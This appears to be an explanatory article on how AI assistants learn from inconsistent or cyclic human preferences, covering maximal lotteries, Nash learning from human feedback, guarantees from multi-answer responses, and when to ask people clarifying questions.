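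People forced to choose between incomparable options can also look irrational, because they may choose differently each time, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves. An assistant that mistakes this for poor judgement has less reason to leave decisions to them. The same paper shows that if people do sometimes err, an assistant will keep deferring to them only if it represents its uncertainty about what they want. If the assistant had only the estimate of $26.21, it would decline the cover at $28 and have no reason to ask.

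### A lottery that no option beats

Another policy is to choose at random, with probabilities that no single option can beat on average. The margin of y over z is the share of choices for y minus the share for z. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities under which the average margin against every option is zero or positive.

In the cycle with two-thirds majorities, each margin is 1/3. Let p(a), p(b) and p(c) be the lottery's probabilities of drawing a, b and c. Against b, the lottery gains 1/3 when it draws a and loses 1/3 when it draws c, so p(a) must be at least p(c) for the lottery not to lose on average. Similarly, p(b) must be at least p(a) for it not to lose to c, and p(c) must be at least p(b) for it not to lose to a. All three probabilities must therefore be 1/3.

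Unequal majorities change the result. Suppose 80 percent choose a over b, 60 percent choose b over c, and 60 percent choose c over a. The lottery picks c 60 percent of the time and each of the others 20 percent of the time. With equally frequent comparisons, Bradley–Terry would rank a first because it has the highest average share of votes. If one option beats every other, the lottery always picks it, even if its majorities are narrow.

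Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to chatbots. Developers first train a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, without giving each answer a score. They then train the chatbot against versions of itself, aiming for a distribution of answers that people prefer to any rival's at least half the time.

Halpern and colleagues report a theoretical advantage of maximal lotteries for groups of people. Suppose each person values answers between 0 and 1, makes one comparison, and follows a Bradley–Terry model in which a number η measures how reliably they choose the answer they value more. When η is large, the best possible average value can be up to about η/2 times what a maximal lottery achieves, and no rule can guarantee a smaller ratio from these data. If the learner always chooses the answer with the highest Bradley–Terry score, the ratio can be about twice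 as large.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, consider Nash learning too pessimistic because it prepares for the worst possible rival. Their alternative repeatedly replaces the current answer, favouring new answers that people prefer to it. They prove that when scores can represent all but a small part of the preferences, the first round of either method gives nearly the same result as fitting scores. The remaining part starts to affect the result in the second round, and later rounds change little.

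In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a language model judged chatbots' answers on the Arena-Hard test. A chatbot trained with the cyclic term and a new self-play method won 46.8 percent of comparisons, while one trained with Bradley–Terry scores and an existing self-play method won 40.9 percent. Because the self-play methods also differed, the cyclic term may not account for the whole gain.

Nash learning can also leave minorities without the answer they prefer. If 60 percent of users prefer one answer and 40 percent prefer another, it always gives the first. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, propose showing several answers and letting the user pick. They prove that, whatever single answer a rival gives, a chatbot showing k answers can guarantee at least a k/(k + 1) probability that the user likes one of them as much. That is 67 percent for two answers and 75 percent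 for three, and no method can guarantee a higher probability. The formula comes from the case where the rival draws its answer from the same distribution, so each of the k + 1 answers is equally likely to be the user's favourite. A Nash-trained chatbot may repeat the same answer, so drawing several from it can't guarantee much more than 50 percent.

A lottery makes less sense for one person. It would pick the nearest place only a third of the time, whereas a learner that knew the day could always pick it. A person with a stable cycle of preferences will prefer another option to whichever one the lottery draws. In that case, the lottery avoids favouring one option arbitrarily but doesn't resolve the conflict.

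### Asking the next question

The assistant could instead ask the person to choose between a healthy day and $25, and then between an hour and $25. Their answers show which of the three exchange rates doesn't fit:

| Healthy day or $25? | Hour or $25? | Rate that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Day | $25 | Exercise |
| Day | Hour | Work |
| $25 | $25 | Insurance |
| $25 | Hour | All three |

This works only if the answers don't depend on how the assistant asks. If the person chooses the day when the question mentions insurance and the money when it mentions pay, the assistant has found another framing effect rather than a mistaken rate. It could then show the person the conflict and let them decide which rate to change. Some people may refuse to change anything, as some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did.

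With thousands of possible questions, a program needs a way to choose the next one. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes active preference learning, in which the program picks the comparison that should reveal most about the unknown preferences. Under a standard Bradley–Terry model, an answer reveals most about the difference between two options' scores when those scores are nearly equal.

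A near-even split is a poor guide, though, if people can't see an important difference between the options, as in Xing's model of limited attention. Making that difference easier to see helps with such a pair, but choosing questions cleverly doesn't.

Response times can also help. In the visual comparisons that Xing analysed, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. These judgements had correct answers, so the result may not apply to preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a reward model can't adapt to every new person from a few two-way choices alone, but can if it also has response times and people's decisions follow a standard model of how evidence builds up.

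Questions take up people's time, so the assistant should ask only when enough is at stake. If a healthy day is worth between $20 and $30 to someone, declining cover that costs $28 per healthy day gained loses them at most $2 per day. If the cover would gain them one healthy day, a question that takes more than $2 worth of their time isn't worth asking, but if it would gain them 50, up to $100 is at stake.
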